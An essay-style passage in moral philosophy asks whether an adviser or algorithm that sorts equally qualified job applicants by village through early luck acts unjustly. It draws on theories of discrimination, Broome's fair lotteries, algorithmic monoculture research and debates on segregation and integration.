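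Some defenders of harm-based accounts reply that Helen has a bad character but does nothing wrong. Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, supports this reply with the example of Adam, a student who gives less weight to Fatima's interests because she is Arabic. If he leaves her out of his study group for this reason, she loses something. But suppose he also enjoys the company of Arabic people, the two biases cancel out, and he invites her. He discounts her interests as much as before, yet Thomsen sees nothing wrong with the invitation. Slavny and Parr object that if motives never affect whether an act is permissible, we have to accept other strange results. For example, someone whose family will die unless she robs a post office would act permissibly even if she robbed it only for the thrill, which they deny.

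Others look for a hidden harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berndt Rasmussen suggests that being the object of a bad attitude is a harm in itself, even if it doesn't lower a person's wellbeing. Ishida suggests that Helen frustrates the applicants' reasonable preference not to face discrimination. But the harm of discrimination can't be what makes this preference reasonable, because the preference is supposed to explain that harm. If the preference is reasonable for another reason, that reason probably explains the wrong too.

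Thomsen points to a more ordinary harm. Helen's scheme could contribute to an all-white Cambridge and an all-black Oxford, which might divide people even if both universities taught equally well. He also imagines a Helen who has no prejudice and sorts the applicants by race only to win a drunken bet. This seems to him about as objectionable as the original case, so he doubts that disrespect explains what is wrong with either.

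A different reply, based on Arneson's view, is that discrimination is usually harmful, and that people may do less harm overall by following a general rule against it than by judging each case for themselves. Helen then breaks a good rule even if she is right that her scheme is harmless. The reply also applies to the adviser, since someone who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed is a poor judge of whether rejecting them does harm. But a rule against using group membership as evidence would have drawbacks where groups really differ, so whether we should adopt one depends partly on how often employers mistake luck for a difference between groups.

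If Slavny and Parr are right about Helen, the fourth premise is false as stated. That doesn't show that the adviser wrongs anyone, because the adviser isn't trying to avoid Wekis' company. The version with the bet is closer to Toma City, but we may be troubled there by the separation of the races or the abuse of an official position.

### Interests, messages and the freedom to choose

An adviser without prejudice might still show people too little respect. Larry Alexander originally held that discrimination is disrespectful when it rests on a false belief that some people have less moral worth. The adviser believes only that Wekis may be worse doctors, which is compatible with believing that Wekis matter as much as anyone.

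Eidelson's account covers more cases, because it concerns how people make decisions. On his view, we respect someone as an equal only if we try to find out what their interests are and give those interests the same weight as other people's, unless we have a good reason to discount them. We can test the adviser with a simple model. Suppose they recommend the applicant with the highest value of

p + w × b

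where p is the applicant's estimated chance of success, b is what the job is worth to the applicant, and w is the weight the adviser gives to that applicant's interests. A prejudiced adviser would use a smaller w for Wekis. If w is the same for everyone and the job is worth the same to everyone, then w × b is the same for all four applicants and makes no difference to the ranking. After ten Tufa successes, the Tufa still wins by 0.92 to 0.5. So a whole city could become sorted even though the adviser gave everyone's interests full and equal weight.

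An adviser who thinks only about the score sets w to zero for everybody. The test in Thomsen's more precise version of the account is whether the chooser discounts some people's interests more heavily than others', and this adviser doesn't. The adviser may show too little concern for applicants in general, but a successful Tufa could make the same complaint.

Deborah Hellman's account concerns what an act expresses, whatever the person doing it intends. Given how employers have treated women in the past, sacking a woman because of her sex can demean her. Sacking someone for the number of syllables in their surname has no such meaning. The adviser has the power over applicants that Hellman thinks is necessary to demean them, but the villages have no history that would make an early refusal demeaning, though a refusal after decades of sorting might be.

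Critics doubt that social meaning matters independently of harm and disrespect. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tourist who uses a foreign slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist couldn't have known better, it is unclear that they have done anything wrong.

Sophia Moreau's account fits Toma City better, since it doesn't depend on the chooser's attitudes. She thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals by lowering their group's standing in society, by denying them a good they need to take part as equals, or by reducing their deliberative freedom. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to make decisions about one's own life without always having to treat a trait such as race or sex as a drawback. A young Weki who would like to be a doctor, but has never seen a Weki doctor, has to ask whether medical training is worth the risk for someone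 from her village, while a Tufa with the same marks doesn't. The Weki has this burden even if no employer thinks badly of Wekis and every Weki has a job.

Moreau accepts that people have no right to deliberative freedom where it would unduly set back other people's interests. In the pure game, hiring Weki doctors would not make the mayor worse off on average, although the adviser can't know this in advance. Other philosophers question whether the loss of deliberative freedom is a separate wrong. They think people have to keep a trait constantly in mind only if it disadvantages them in many parts of life, and that the real problem is then their group's low standing. But a pattern in one profession could be enough to put the young Weki off medicine, even if her village did well in everything else.

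### "You did not treat me as an individual"

A rejected Weki might also complain that the adviser looked at her village rather than at her. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) examines this kind of complaint through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at the Dewey's lunch counter had told staff not to serve young troublemakers, which the staff took to mean anyone who looked gay. Protesters handed out leaflets about the worth of the individual and how each person behaved.

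The complaint can't be that judging people by their group is always wrong. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong.

More careful versions of the complaint allow for this. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Eidelson requires us to give reasonable weight to available evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and not to belittle their ability to make their own choices. Neither version supports a complaint by the Weki in the game, because the adviser can see only her village. If she had brought an exam result and the adviser had ignored it, she could complain on Lippert-Rasmussen's version, and probably on Eidelson's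 too, since exam results partly reflect a person's own efforts. More exploration wouldn't answer that complaint, because an adviser who tried more Wekis would learn about Wekis in general but nothing further about her.

Beeghly also finds these versions too lenient. A bigot on a passing bus sees the protesters outside Dewey's and thinks of them as degenerates. He can't stop to find out anything about them, so he may meet both standards, yet he clearly wrongs them. Lippert-Rasmussen's version also doesn't explain why failing to treat someone as an individual matters. Someone who ignores information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat it as an individual, but she does nothing unethical. Beeghly concludes that the complaint applies only in some cases and always depends on a more basic objection.

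The more basic objection may be that statistical discrimination treats people as objects. Nørregaard (2025) argues in *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?* that even accurate statistics can lead us to treat people as "mere containers of statistical probabilities". We do this when we reduce someone to one or a few traits and use that reduction for a purpose that goes against their interests. The adviser reduces a Weki to her village and turns her down for the sake of the score. But the rules of the game have already hidden everything else about her, so it may be the rules that treat her as an object.

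Mogensen's objection applies to the adviser more directly. Mogensen holds that it is wrong to some degree to treat people worse because of a judgement about their merits based on a trait, if they are not responsible for having the trait or for others relying on it. The Weki did not choose her village or the results of earlier Wekis. Losing a lottery would be different, because a lottery involves no judgement about anyone's merits. The wrong is slight, though. Mogensen thinks insurers commit the same wrong when they charge a man more because men in general drive more dangerously, and that they may still be justified.

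### Three changes to the case

The accounts differ more clearly if we change the chooser or the group. In the first variant, the adviser knows that the preference for Tufas began with a coin toss. In the second, a program with no attitudes makes the choices by Thompson sampling. In the third, the original adviser chooses, but the law barred Wekis from medicine until a year ago. The table shows whether passing over Wekis is wrong on each account.

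| What would make it wrong | Adviser who knows about the coin toss | Program without attitudes | Wekis with a history of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's lives overall | If the jobs are unequal | If the jobs are unequal | If the jobs are unequal |
| Adding to the disadvantage of a badly off group | Only once Wekis have fallen behind | Only once Wekis have fallen behind | Yes |
| Discounting interests (Eidelson) | Only if the adviser ignores what Wekis lose | No, though its users may do so | Only if the adviser ignores what Wekis lose |
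| Demeaning message (Hellman) | No | No | Yes |
| Less deliberative freedom (Moreau) | Once Wekis know the pattern | Once Wekis know the pattern | Yes |
| Ignoring available information about a person | No | No | No |
| Judging merit by an unchosen trait | Yes, slightly | No | Yes, seriously |

Knowing about the coin toss doesn't change what happens to the applicants, so it doesn't affect the harm-based accounts. The Tufas' good record is still evidence about Tufas, but the adviser now has less excuse for treating the Wekis' missing record as evidence about Wekis. Moreau argues elsewhere that someone can disadvantage a group through negligence, by giving its members' interests less weight than other people's. An adviser who knows how the pattern began and never considers how it harms the Wekis seems negligent. But an adviser who considers this and still thinks a Tufa is the safer choice for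 the mayor isn't obviously disrespectful. If the adviser also learned that the villages were identical, they would no longer have a reason to think a Tufa safer.

The program can't disrespect anyone, so accounts based on disrespect apply only to the people who use it. Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a related conclusion in *‘Indirect Discrimination’ Is a Useful Legal but Not a Useful Moral Concept* about policies that disproportionately disadvantage a socially salient group without reflecting any objectionable mental state. He argues that such policies are not wrong in themselves, which leaves open whether their effects make them wrong.

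Mogensen's principle doesn't cover the program either, since it concerns a chooser's beliefs and reasons. If the mayor accepts the program's recommendations without knowing that it uses villages, nobody has judged the Weki by her village, but she has still lost the job. It is therefore hard to believe that the objection to sorting is only about how the chooser thinks. The encyclopedia describes other cases in which harm-based accounts have the opposite problem, because nobody suffers but the act still seems wrong.

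A history of exclusion makes the most difference. Wekis are already worse off, a refusal now recalls the ban, and a young Weki has more reason to worry about her village when she chooses a career. In the table, Mogensen's slight unfairness becomes a serious one because each refusal adds to a pattern of injustices that together hold Wekis back. Mogensen borrows Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage, where a single wire hardly restricts the bird but the wires together keep it in.

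The history could also change what respect requires in the model above. If a medical post is worth more to a Weki because so few other good jobs are open to her, b is larger for her than for a Tufa, and their interests no longer cancel out when weighted equally. She should get the job if the extra value, multiplied by w, exceeds the Tufa's lead of 0.42. An adviser who assumes the job is worth the same to everyone would then give her interests too little weight, even without any hostility towards Wekis.

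Another of Hellman's objections applies here: we can compound an earlier injustice by relying on its results. Her argument concerns the use of apparently neutral criteria, as when an employer selects for educational qualifications that a minority lacks because of past discrimination. The adviser relies on a record of successful doctors that contains no Wekis because the law kept them out. By treating that gap as a reason to choose a Tufa, the adviser continues the effect of the ban after its repeal.

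## Whether equal claims call for a lottery

A Weki applicant could object to the sorting even if her life as a whole is no worse for it and nobody thinks less of her. She might say that she had as good a claim to the medical post as the Tufa who got it, but the adviser gave her hardly any chance of getting it. If people with equal claims are entitled to equal chances, the adviser can wrong her without harming her. The fourth premise of the harmlessness argument, that what harms no one is not unjust, would then be false.

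### Claims and chances

John Broome has the best-known theory of fair chances. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires us to choose people at random, and argued that utilitarianism can't answer this adequately. His own answer, in *Fairness* (1990), starts from claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. Suppose a doctor gives the last dose of a drug to a nurse so that the nurse can keep treating patients. Those patients' needs are a reason for the choice, but not part of the nurse's claim.

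On this theory, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. For equal claims, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces the theory to one principle: "Treat equal claims equally." The principle is comparative, so if two patients need the same kidney and the surgeon gives it to neither, the surgeon has treated them equally but wasted a kidney. Giving it to one of them avoids the waste but satisfies only one claim. Broome therefore recommends a lottery, which gives each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" in the form of an equal chance of getting the kidney.

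Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) distinguish claims from benefits in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Once a utilitarian has worked out which of two patients would benefit more, the other patient needs no further consideration. But a claim that loses to another claim still exists, so the patient who lost can still ask what we did about hers.

When claims differ in strength, Broome favours a weighted lottery. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has 49%, he would find it implausible to give the second no chance. A weighted lottery is less attractive when the gap is large. In an objection that Jain and colleagues adapt from Brad Hooker, a patient with a 1% chance of survival wins the kidney and a patient with a 99% chance dies.

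Toma City avoids this difficulty. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of doing the job well, so if merit is the basis of their claims, the claims are equal and each of the four applicants should have a 25% chance of getting it. An employer might answer that nobody has a claim to a job in a private firm, but that answer is harder to defend for an adviser who fills a whole city's posts for its mayor.

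The adviser's score can't reflect any of this, because its expected value is the same with or without a lottery. The economist Peter Diamond described the same problem in 1967. Suppose a good would give either of two people a benefit of 1. The total benefit is 1 whoever gets it, and the expected total from a coin toss is also 1. In standard utility theory, a gamble between two equally good options is as good as either, so we may as well skip the toss and give the good to the first person. Diamond thought this couldn't be right, because only the toss gives the second person a chance.

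The simulated adviser does use chance, but not in the way that Broome recommends. After ten Tufa successes, Thompson sampling gives a Weki a 7% chance of the next job. A weighted lottery would give her much more, even if we measured claims by the adviser's mistaken estimates of 0.92 for the Tufa and 0.5 for each of the others:

Tufa: 0.92 / (0.92 + 3 × 0.5) = 38%

Weki: 0.5 / (0.92 + 3 × 0.5) = 21%

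Thompson sampling weights applicants by how likely each is to be the best, so an applicant who is nearly as good as a rival but very unlikely to be better gets little weight.

### Whether the city has already held its lottery

The adviser's defender can reasonably reply that the Wekis had an equal chance and lost, since any village could have had the early luck that made the Tufas the favourites.

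This reply assumes that the early luck was fair. Saunders (2008) argues in *The equality of lotteries* that we can have reason to prefer a lottery that someone has set up to a "natural" one that may be biased. Most of the language models in the hiring game developed different favourites in different games, but at least one probably leaned towards certain villages from the start. It is much harder to check that an adviser began with no leaning than to check that a die is fair, which anyone can do.

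Even if the start was fair, its timing is a problem. In Broome's theory, as Jain and colleagues explain it, some claims arise only when a good becomes available, so the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company without vacancies. The Weki's claim to a medical post began when the post opened, and by then the Tufas were already the favourites. Her chance then was 7% with a Thompson sampler and zero with an adviser who never explores. It is hard to see how an earlier draw could have partly satisfied a claim that didn't exist yet.

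The defender may insist that the Weki still had a 25% chance, because before the first job nobody knew which village would win. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about software that screens job applications. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of the championship when the season began, and an applicant the software rejects had a chance before she applied. But the team missed the playoffs by losing its own matches, whereas the Weki's prospects depended on how other people's jobs had turned out before she applied for anything.

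Fairness may also require a chance that consists of more than ignorance. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning imagines a rescuer who can save only one of two people and has already written down a name. If you are one of the two and don't know whose name it is, you should put your chance at 50%, just as you would with a coin toss. Henning says the surrogate satisfaction Broome has in mind can't just consist in "being left in the dark about your prospects". A Weki who applies without knowing that the adviser prefers Tufas is in much the same position as the person whose name isn't on the paper.

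Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, proposes a stricter test. We owe losers a reason to accept the result, and a good reason is that they could easily have won. This reason holds only if the person who would have won is much like the actual loser. In one example, students draw numbers that decide which Dutch university they attend. Twenty-five years later, an official uses the same numbers to choose which of two former students gets a scarce good. Their chances were equal when they drew the numbers, but the loser's high number also sent him to Groningen, where he made his friends and began his adult life. With a low number he would have gone elsewhere and become a rather different person, so telling him that he could easily have won gives him little reason to accept the result.

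A Weki who applies in the first week passes this test, because the same woman with the same past would have been the favourite if the adviser had started with a successful Weki. Her daughter may not pass it. If Wekis had been doctors in the city for thirty years, the daughter would have grown up with a different income, school and neighbours, and her parents might never have met. The defence therefore gets weaker as the sorting goes on. Spiekermann's official also uses the old numbers only once, whereas the adviser relies on the same early luck for every medical post.

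### One draw for a village or one for each post

Suppose the mayor fills ten medical posts in one afternoon, so timing isn't a problem, and each post has one applicant from each village. The adviser could roll a four-sided die once and give all ten posts to the winning village, or roll it separately for each post. Each of the forty applicants has a 25% chance under both procedures. If fairness requires only equal chances, the two procedures are equally fair.

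The expected number of posts for the Wekis is also the same, at 2.5. But the chance that they get none is 0.75 with a single roll and 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056, with ten. More posts make no difference to the first figure and quickly reduce the second:

| Number of posts | Chance that Wekis get none, with one roll for all posts | Chance that Wekis get none, with a roll for each post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
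| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 75% | 0.3% |

Broome's theory can explain what is wrong with the single roll if villages have claims of their own. Lotteries are for goods that we can't divide. One post can't be divided, but the adviser can split ten posts into shares of two or three, and the forty jobs in the game into exactly ten per village. If the villages had equal claims, the adviser should share the jobs out instead of assigning them by lottery. It isn't obvious that they do, though, because in Broome's theory claims belong to people, and at the start of the game nobody in Toma City cares which village anyone comes from.

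Individuals have a complaint of their own if they apply more than once. Suppose jobs last a year, ten open every year, and the same forty people apply each time, ten from each village. If the village that wins in the first year keeps winning for ten years, the thirty people from the other villages get no work in that time. With a new lottery every year, each person has a 5.6% chance of getting no work in ten years, so we should expect this to happen to only about two of the forty.

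Before the first draw, everyone can expect 2.5 years of work, whether they get one 25% chance of ten years' work or ten separate 25% chances of one year's work. But the first year of work is usually worth more to someone than the tenth, because it may decide whether they can pay the rent. A resident who didn't know which village would win would therefore have good reason to prefer the yearly lottery.

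Equal chances beforehand also don't excuse every unequal result. If a city's founders rolled a die to decide which village's descendants would own all the land, the roll would treat the villages equally, but it would be unlikely to satisfy someone born landless a century later. Spiekermann thinks we can't justify a lottery only by how it looked in advance, because the loser has to live with the result. We accept unequal results more readily when the losers took part in the draw and can enter another one.

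### When many employers have the same favourite

Separate employers can have much the same effect as separate draws. Suppose 20 employers each have a favourite village, and luck decides each favourite independently. The chance that no employer favours the Wekis is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, and the chance that between two and eight employers favour them is about 0.93. If all 20 employers share one system with a single favourite, the chance that none favours the Wekis is 0.75.

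Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that such differences in scale matter morally. They think that an employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, doesn't normally wrong them, since employers have no general duty to choose efficiently. But when one system applies the same arbitrary criterion across a whole industry, the same people lose most of their opportunities, and a loss that large needs a justification. A system that favours Tufas for no gain has no such justification, though an efficient system might. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by choosing at random between several equally accurate systems for each decision.

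Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared ranking doesn't put more people out of work. If 90 firms fill one job each from 100 candidates, ten people remain jobless either way. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. And if we know nothing about how the rankings work, each possible group of ten has the same chance of being the one left jobless, about one in 17 trillion, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

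They acknowledge an exception, which applies to Toma City. If every available system puts all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared system is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture of systems may not. An adviser who ranks applicants by village does this. Suppose 25 people from each village apply for 60 jobs. A shared ranking of Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, in that order, gives jobs to every Tufa, every Aima, ten Rekus and no Wekis. Sixty employers with independent favourites would hire about fifteen people from each village. Forty people are out of work either way, but under the shared ranking they include every Weki.

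Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance. Even if it required chances of 90% and 10%, they point out, simply giving the job to the stronger candidate would come closer to that than tossing a coin. This is a good reply where merit differs. With four equal claims, though, fairness on Broome's theory requires 25% each, and nothing is further from that than giving the job to the Tufa outright. They expect that a decent algorithm would not exclude the same people every year, because it would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. But a Weki can't change her village, and an employer that never hires Wekis has no record of their performance. (The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared system may explore too little to find the best candidates. Among identical groups there is no best group to miss.)

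*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how far real decisions coincide. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models recommended some applicants based on the results. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Still, when the researchers ran 939 people through 495 models, each person got at least 52 recommendations.

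Bommasani and colleagues compare these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections there overlapped about as much as they would if firms decided independently, so they suggest that the extra overlap may come from relying on a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that had nothing in common. But the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor result on one day could count against an applicant at several firms.

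The same data show how overall figures can hide sorting. The vendor recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning level. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in about 11% of positions. In their extreme example, a system recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet its overall rates for men and women could be equal, just as every village in Toma City could get ten jobs.

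Employers might have their own reason to avoid such uniformity. If every firm interviews the same top scorers, the firms compete for a few people and some fail to fill their jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) examines whether firms that anticipate this would make applicants' results less uniform. In Toma City, this reason would be weak as long as there were enough Tufas for every employer.

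Jain and colleagues want organisations to randomise on purpose. Besides Broome's argument about claims, they give one based on uncertainty. Scores contain errors, and a fixed cut-off makes the same people suffer from those errors repeatedly. They suggest a partial lottery. With 100 places and 400 applicants, the 50 highest scorers would get places, and the next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50. In one of their simulations, this lowered the expected success of those selected by about 2%. When more than two organisations were choosing, the share of people whom every organisation rejected also fell by over a fifth.

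The method was also tested on Swiss data about unemployed people. Picking those with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment was right only 63% of the time, and a partial lottery did less than one percentage point worse.

### Choosing without a lottery

Other philosophers deny that we owe anyone a lottery. Someone who lives near two equally good bakers can buy from the one on the left for years without tossing a coin, and the other baker has no grounds for complaint. Henning defends a similar position even where lives are at stake. If you can reach only one of two castaways, he finds no convincing argument that you must toss a coin rather than just pick one.

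Much of Henning's case is against the idea that a chance is a partial substitute for the good itself. Suppose several hungry people want one can of food. If we hand out can openers before we decide who gets the can, everyone has a reason to want an opener. But giving everyone an opener would be no better than giving one person an opener with the can, and an opener is no consolation to people who stay hungry. Henning thinks chances are similar. They help us calculate our prospects, but they aren't an extra benefit.

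Henning supports this with a variation on the rescuer's note. Suppose you think it slightly more likely than not that the name on the paper is yours. If a coin toss had a value of its own for you, it could make sense to prefer the toss purely to meet your need to survive, even though it makes you less likely to survive. That seems absurd. Broome's supporters could say instead that a lottery is a fair procedure, whether or not it benefits the loser, or that it is the only option everyone has good reason to accept. Henning considers and rejects both defences.

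If Henning is right, the Weki can't demand a lottery, but the adviser's defender also can't reply that the city has already held one. A past chance that does nothing for the people who lost can't make up for the jobs they don't get. And if past chances do matter, later applicants should have chances of their own. The defender would do better to drop the appeal to early luck and say that the adviser may choose anyone from a set of equals.

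That is plausible for a single choice, but less so for a policy that covers a whole city. When one customer goes elsewhere, the baker on the right loses only that customer, and other people will make other choices. If everyone in town follows the same recommendation, she loses her business, even though no customer treats her any differently. Similarly, the adviser fills all forty jobs, so no one else's choices can offset the adviser's habits.

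People who accept arbitrary choice can still value lotteries as a guard against bias. Saunders, using the example of a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, argues that a lottery keeps out unjust influences when claims are equal. Someone who says they are choosing on a whim may be favouring people like themselves, and nobody else can easily tell. Even an unprejudiced adviser may mistake luck for merit after a run of good Tufa hires, and a lottery protects applicants from this mistake too.

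Suppose the adviser knows the villages are identical, rolls a die in public and gives every medical post to the winning village. There is then no bias to guard against and no false belief. Someone who values lotteries only as a safeguard, but still objects to this city, must object to all of its doctors coming from one village.

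## Whether segregation without group differences is unjust

Someone might object to a city whose doctors all come from one village even if every applicant had a fair chance. Because this objection is to the city as a whole and not to a single hire, it tests the fourth premise of the harmlessness argument, that what harms no one is not unjust, at the level of a society. Whether the city is unjust depends largely on what work people from the other villages do.

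### Two versions of Toma City

Suppose the sorting in Toma City is complete and has lasted thirty years. Tufas are doctors, Rekus are cleaners, and people from the other two villages do other work. In one version, the *equal city*, every job pays $60,000 and carries the same respect and influence. In the other, the *stratified city*, doctors earn $90,000 and cleaners $30,000, and people look up to doctors and down on cleaners.

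The stratified city seems worse, but that may be only because some of its jobs are so much better than others. To see what the sorting adds, we can compare the stratified city with a *mixed city*, which has the same unequal jobs but fills each kind of job from all four villages. The same number of people earn $30,000 in both cities, and the cities differ only in which people those are.

Under the principle economists call anonymity, this difference doesn't matter. Loury (1987) explains in *Why Should We Care about Group Inequality?* that, on this principle, a decision-maker should be indifferent between two distributions of rewards that differ only in who gets which reward. This looks like ordinary impartiality, since a Reku's welfare should count for as much as a Tufa's, but it seems to imply that the stratified city is no worse than the mixed one. Anyone who worries about poor cleaners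 should then try to raise cleaners' pay rather than count how many of them are Rekus.

In *Who Cares about Racial Inequality?* (Loury 2000), Loury accepts that a person's race is ethically irrelevant in itself. He answers that who holds which job still matters because it affects what happens next. Young people learn what they could do with their talents from dinner conversations, family friends and business owners who offer summer jobs, and such contacts tend to stay within groups. Suppose a Reku child knows 15 working adults from her village. In the mixed city, where a quarter of the jobs are medical, there is a 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%, chance that at least one of them is a doctor. In the stratified city the chance is zero. So the two cities have the same incomes today but offer children different prospects, and someone who believes in anonymity can prefer the mixed city for that reason.

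A Reku child in the equal city doesn't know any doctors either, but she knows plenty of people with good jobs. She still loses something if she wants to be a doctor. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that people shut out of a position lose not only its pay but also the fulfilment of doing that work well. But a Tufa who would rather do another village's work has the same complaint. The equal city limits everyone's choices to about the same extent, so the trouble isn't that one village does better than another.

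The equal city is also fragile. Suppose the pay for one of the four kinds of work falls from $60,000 to $40,000. If each village's workers were spread evenly across the four kinds, every village would lose an average of $5,000 per worker. In the equal city, one village loses $20,000 per worker and the others lose nothing. The people who lose pay can't easily borrow from relatives and neighbours, who have lost just as much.

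In the stratified city, the sorting leaves Rekus worse off overall, so an objector can reject the third premise, that the sorting harms no one, without disputing the fourth. The equal city is a more direct test of the fourth premise.

### Whether separation is a wrong in itself

In *The Imperative of Integration*, Elizabeth Anderson argues that segregation remains a key cause of African Americans' disadvantages, and that integration is needed to overcome them and build a better democracy. In her view, segregation cuts a group off from useful contacts, good jobs and public services, and the resulting disadvantage makes other people think less of the group. It also allows officials and professionals from the dominant group to remain ignorant of everyone else's problems. She counts separate roles as segregation, as well as separate neighbourhoods. For example, Black servants in the old American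 South worked in white families' homes, but in a role that kept the groups apart. Toma City is segregated in this sense even if Tufa doctors and Reku cleaners meet every day at the hospital.

The argument about democracy could apply even where everyone earns the same. If all the judges and senior officials were Tufas, Rekus would have less power, however well the city paid and respected its cleaners, so the city would be stratified after all. Segregation would be much less worrying if one village supplied the opticians and another the music teachers.

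Anderson's evidence comes from a country where law and violence helped to create segregation, so we can't assume that separation always has the same effects. In *Commentary on Anderson*, Sheth is entirely persuaded by the evidence that segregation produces structural inequality in the United States, but notes Anderson's observation that the data differ for Asian and some Latino migrants.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby also starts from the disadvantages of Black Americans, including those in wealth, income, education, employment and life expectancy (Shelby 2014, *Integration, Inequality, and Imperatives of Justice*). But Shelby doesn't think separation is unjust in itself. According to Shrage (2020, *Rethinking the Integration Paradigm of Racial Justice*), Shelby holds that "residential integration is not a requirement of corrective justice" and warns against treating it as a cure for ghetto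 poverty. Shelby builds on the work of Iris Marion Young, who thought segregation is wrong because of the material disadvantages it creates, not because groups live apart. Young added that integration programmes help only a few people at a time and can isolate them from others they relied on.

Madva, in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice*, describes the dispute as being about whether to prioritize bringing groups together or building wealth and political power within the black community. Madva leans towards Shelby's side but considers many of Shelby's criticisms of integration misguided. Poama (2017), in *Staying in or moving out?*, goes further and treats the rejection of integration as a weakness in Shelby's theory. The two aims may be compatible. *Toward a reconciliation of integration and racial solidarity* presents integration as a gradual process that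 allows strong loyalties within a group.

Anderson and Shelby would both have reason to condemn the stratified city, though they might begin with different remedies. Anderson's argument favours getting Rekus into medicine, while Shelby's might favour better pay for cleaners and better schools in the Reku district. But Shelby's defence of separation is mainly about where people live, and many people want to live near others like themselves. In Toma City, the adviser divided the occupations by village without the residents choosing it. Rekus could live near one another and still work in every occupation, so someone who agrees with Shelby about housing can consistently object to the sorting of jobs.

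### Just steps from a fair start

It is often hard to tell from a segregated pattern whether anyone wanted it. Loury's 1987 essay summarises an argument by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose every household would like its own group to be the majority in its neighbourhood, but would be content with 49 households in 100 from the other group. Only one group can be the majority in a mixed neighbourhood, so the other group's households have a reason to move. Complete separation is then the only arrangement that satisfies every household, even though none of them sought it.

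A group's success doesn't show how others have treated it either. Loury cites Thomas Sowell's examples of minorities, such as the Chinese in South-East Asia, who did better economically than the people who oppressed them. Similarly, a visitor who saw only Tufa doctors in Toma City couldn't tell whether the adviser disliked Rekus or had happened to get good results from a few Tufas. If the justice of the pattern depends on how it arose, the visitor would have to learn its history to judge it.

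Robert Nozick makes history decisive in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Applied to Toma City, the argument runs:

1. The villages' starting positions were just.
2. Each hire was a just step.
3. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

The sorted city is therefore just. Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in logic, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick suggests that if the fans had a right to their money, no one can complain about the result.

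The starting positions in the hiring game are hard to fault, since nobody has excluded any village and none has an advantage. The hires are less like the fans' payments, because the fans spend their own money, while the adviser fills posts that belong to the city, and public officials usually can't give posts to whomever they like. People who don't care for basketball also keep their 25 cents, whereas a Weki who first applies in the thirtieth year has a lower chance of being hired because of earlier choices she had no part in.

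The third premise is the most doubtful. Some properties can be lost over many small steps even if no single step seems to remove them. Taking a bucket of water from a full reservoir leaves it practically full, but taking a million buckets may not. Nozick needs justice to survive any number of steps, as truth does in a proof. He can say that a just distribution is one with a history free of injustice, but his opponents deny exactly that. He also accepts that if every other water hole in the desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever they like, even though they did nothing wrong. This exception is narrow, because it protects people only from being worse off than they would be without private property, so a cleaner on $30,000 probably couldn't appeal to it.

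Rawls rejects the third premise. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, he argues that justice applies first to a society's basic structure, the way its main institutions fit together and shape the division of advantages. One of his reasons is that fair transactions can gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair. Suppose each family in the stratified city has one earner and saves a tenth of its income. After twenty years, a doctor's family has $180,000 and a cleaner's family has $60,000. If medical training costs $100,000, only the doctor's family can pay for it. Nobody has cheated, but the next generation doesn't start out equal. Rawls therefore thinks institutions such as taxes and public schools have to keep restoring fair conditions.

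Rawls also holds that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. This principle is often hard to apply to real groups, because people disagree about whether unequal results reflect different abilities or aims. Much of that difficulty disappears when the groups are identical. If Reku children are as able and as willing as Tufa children but have much worse prospects, the stratified city violates the principle. In the equal city, the two groups have equal prospects of a good income but not of a medical career.

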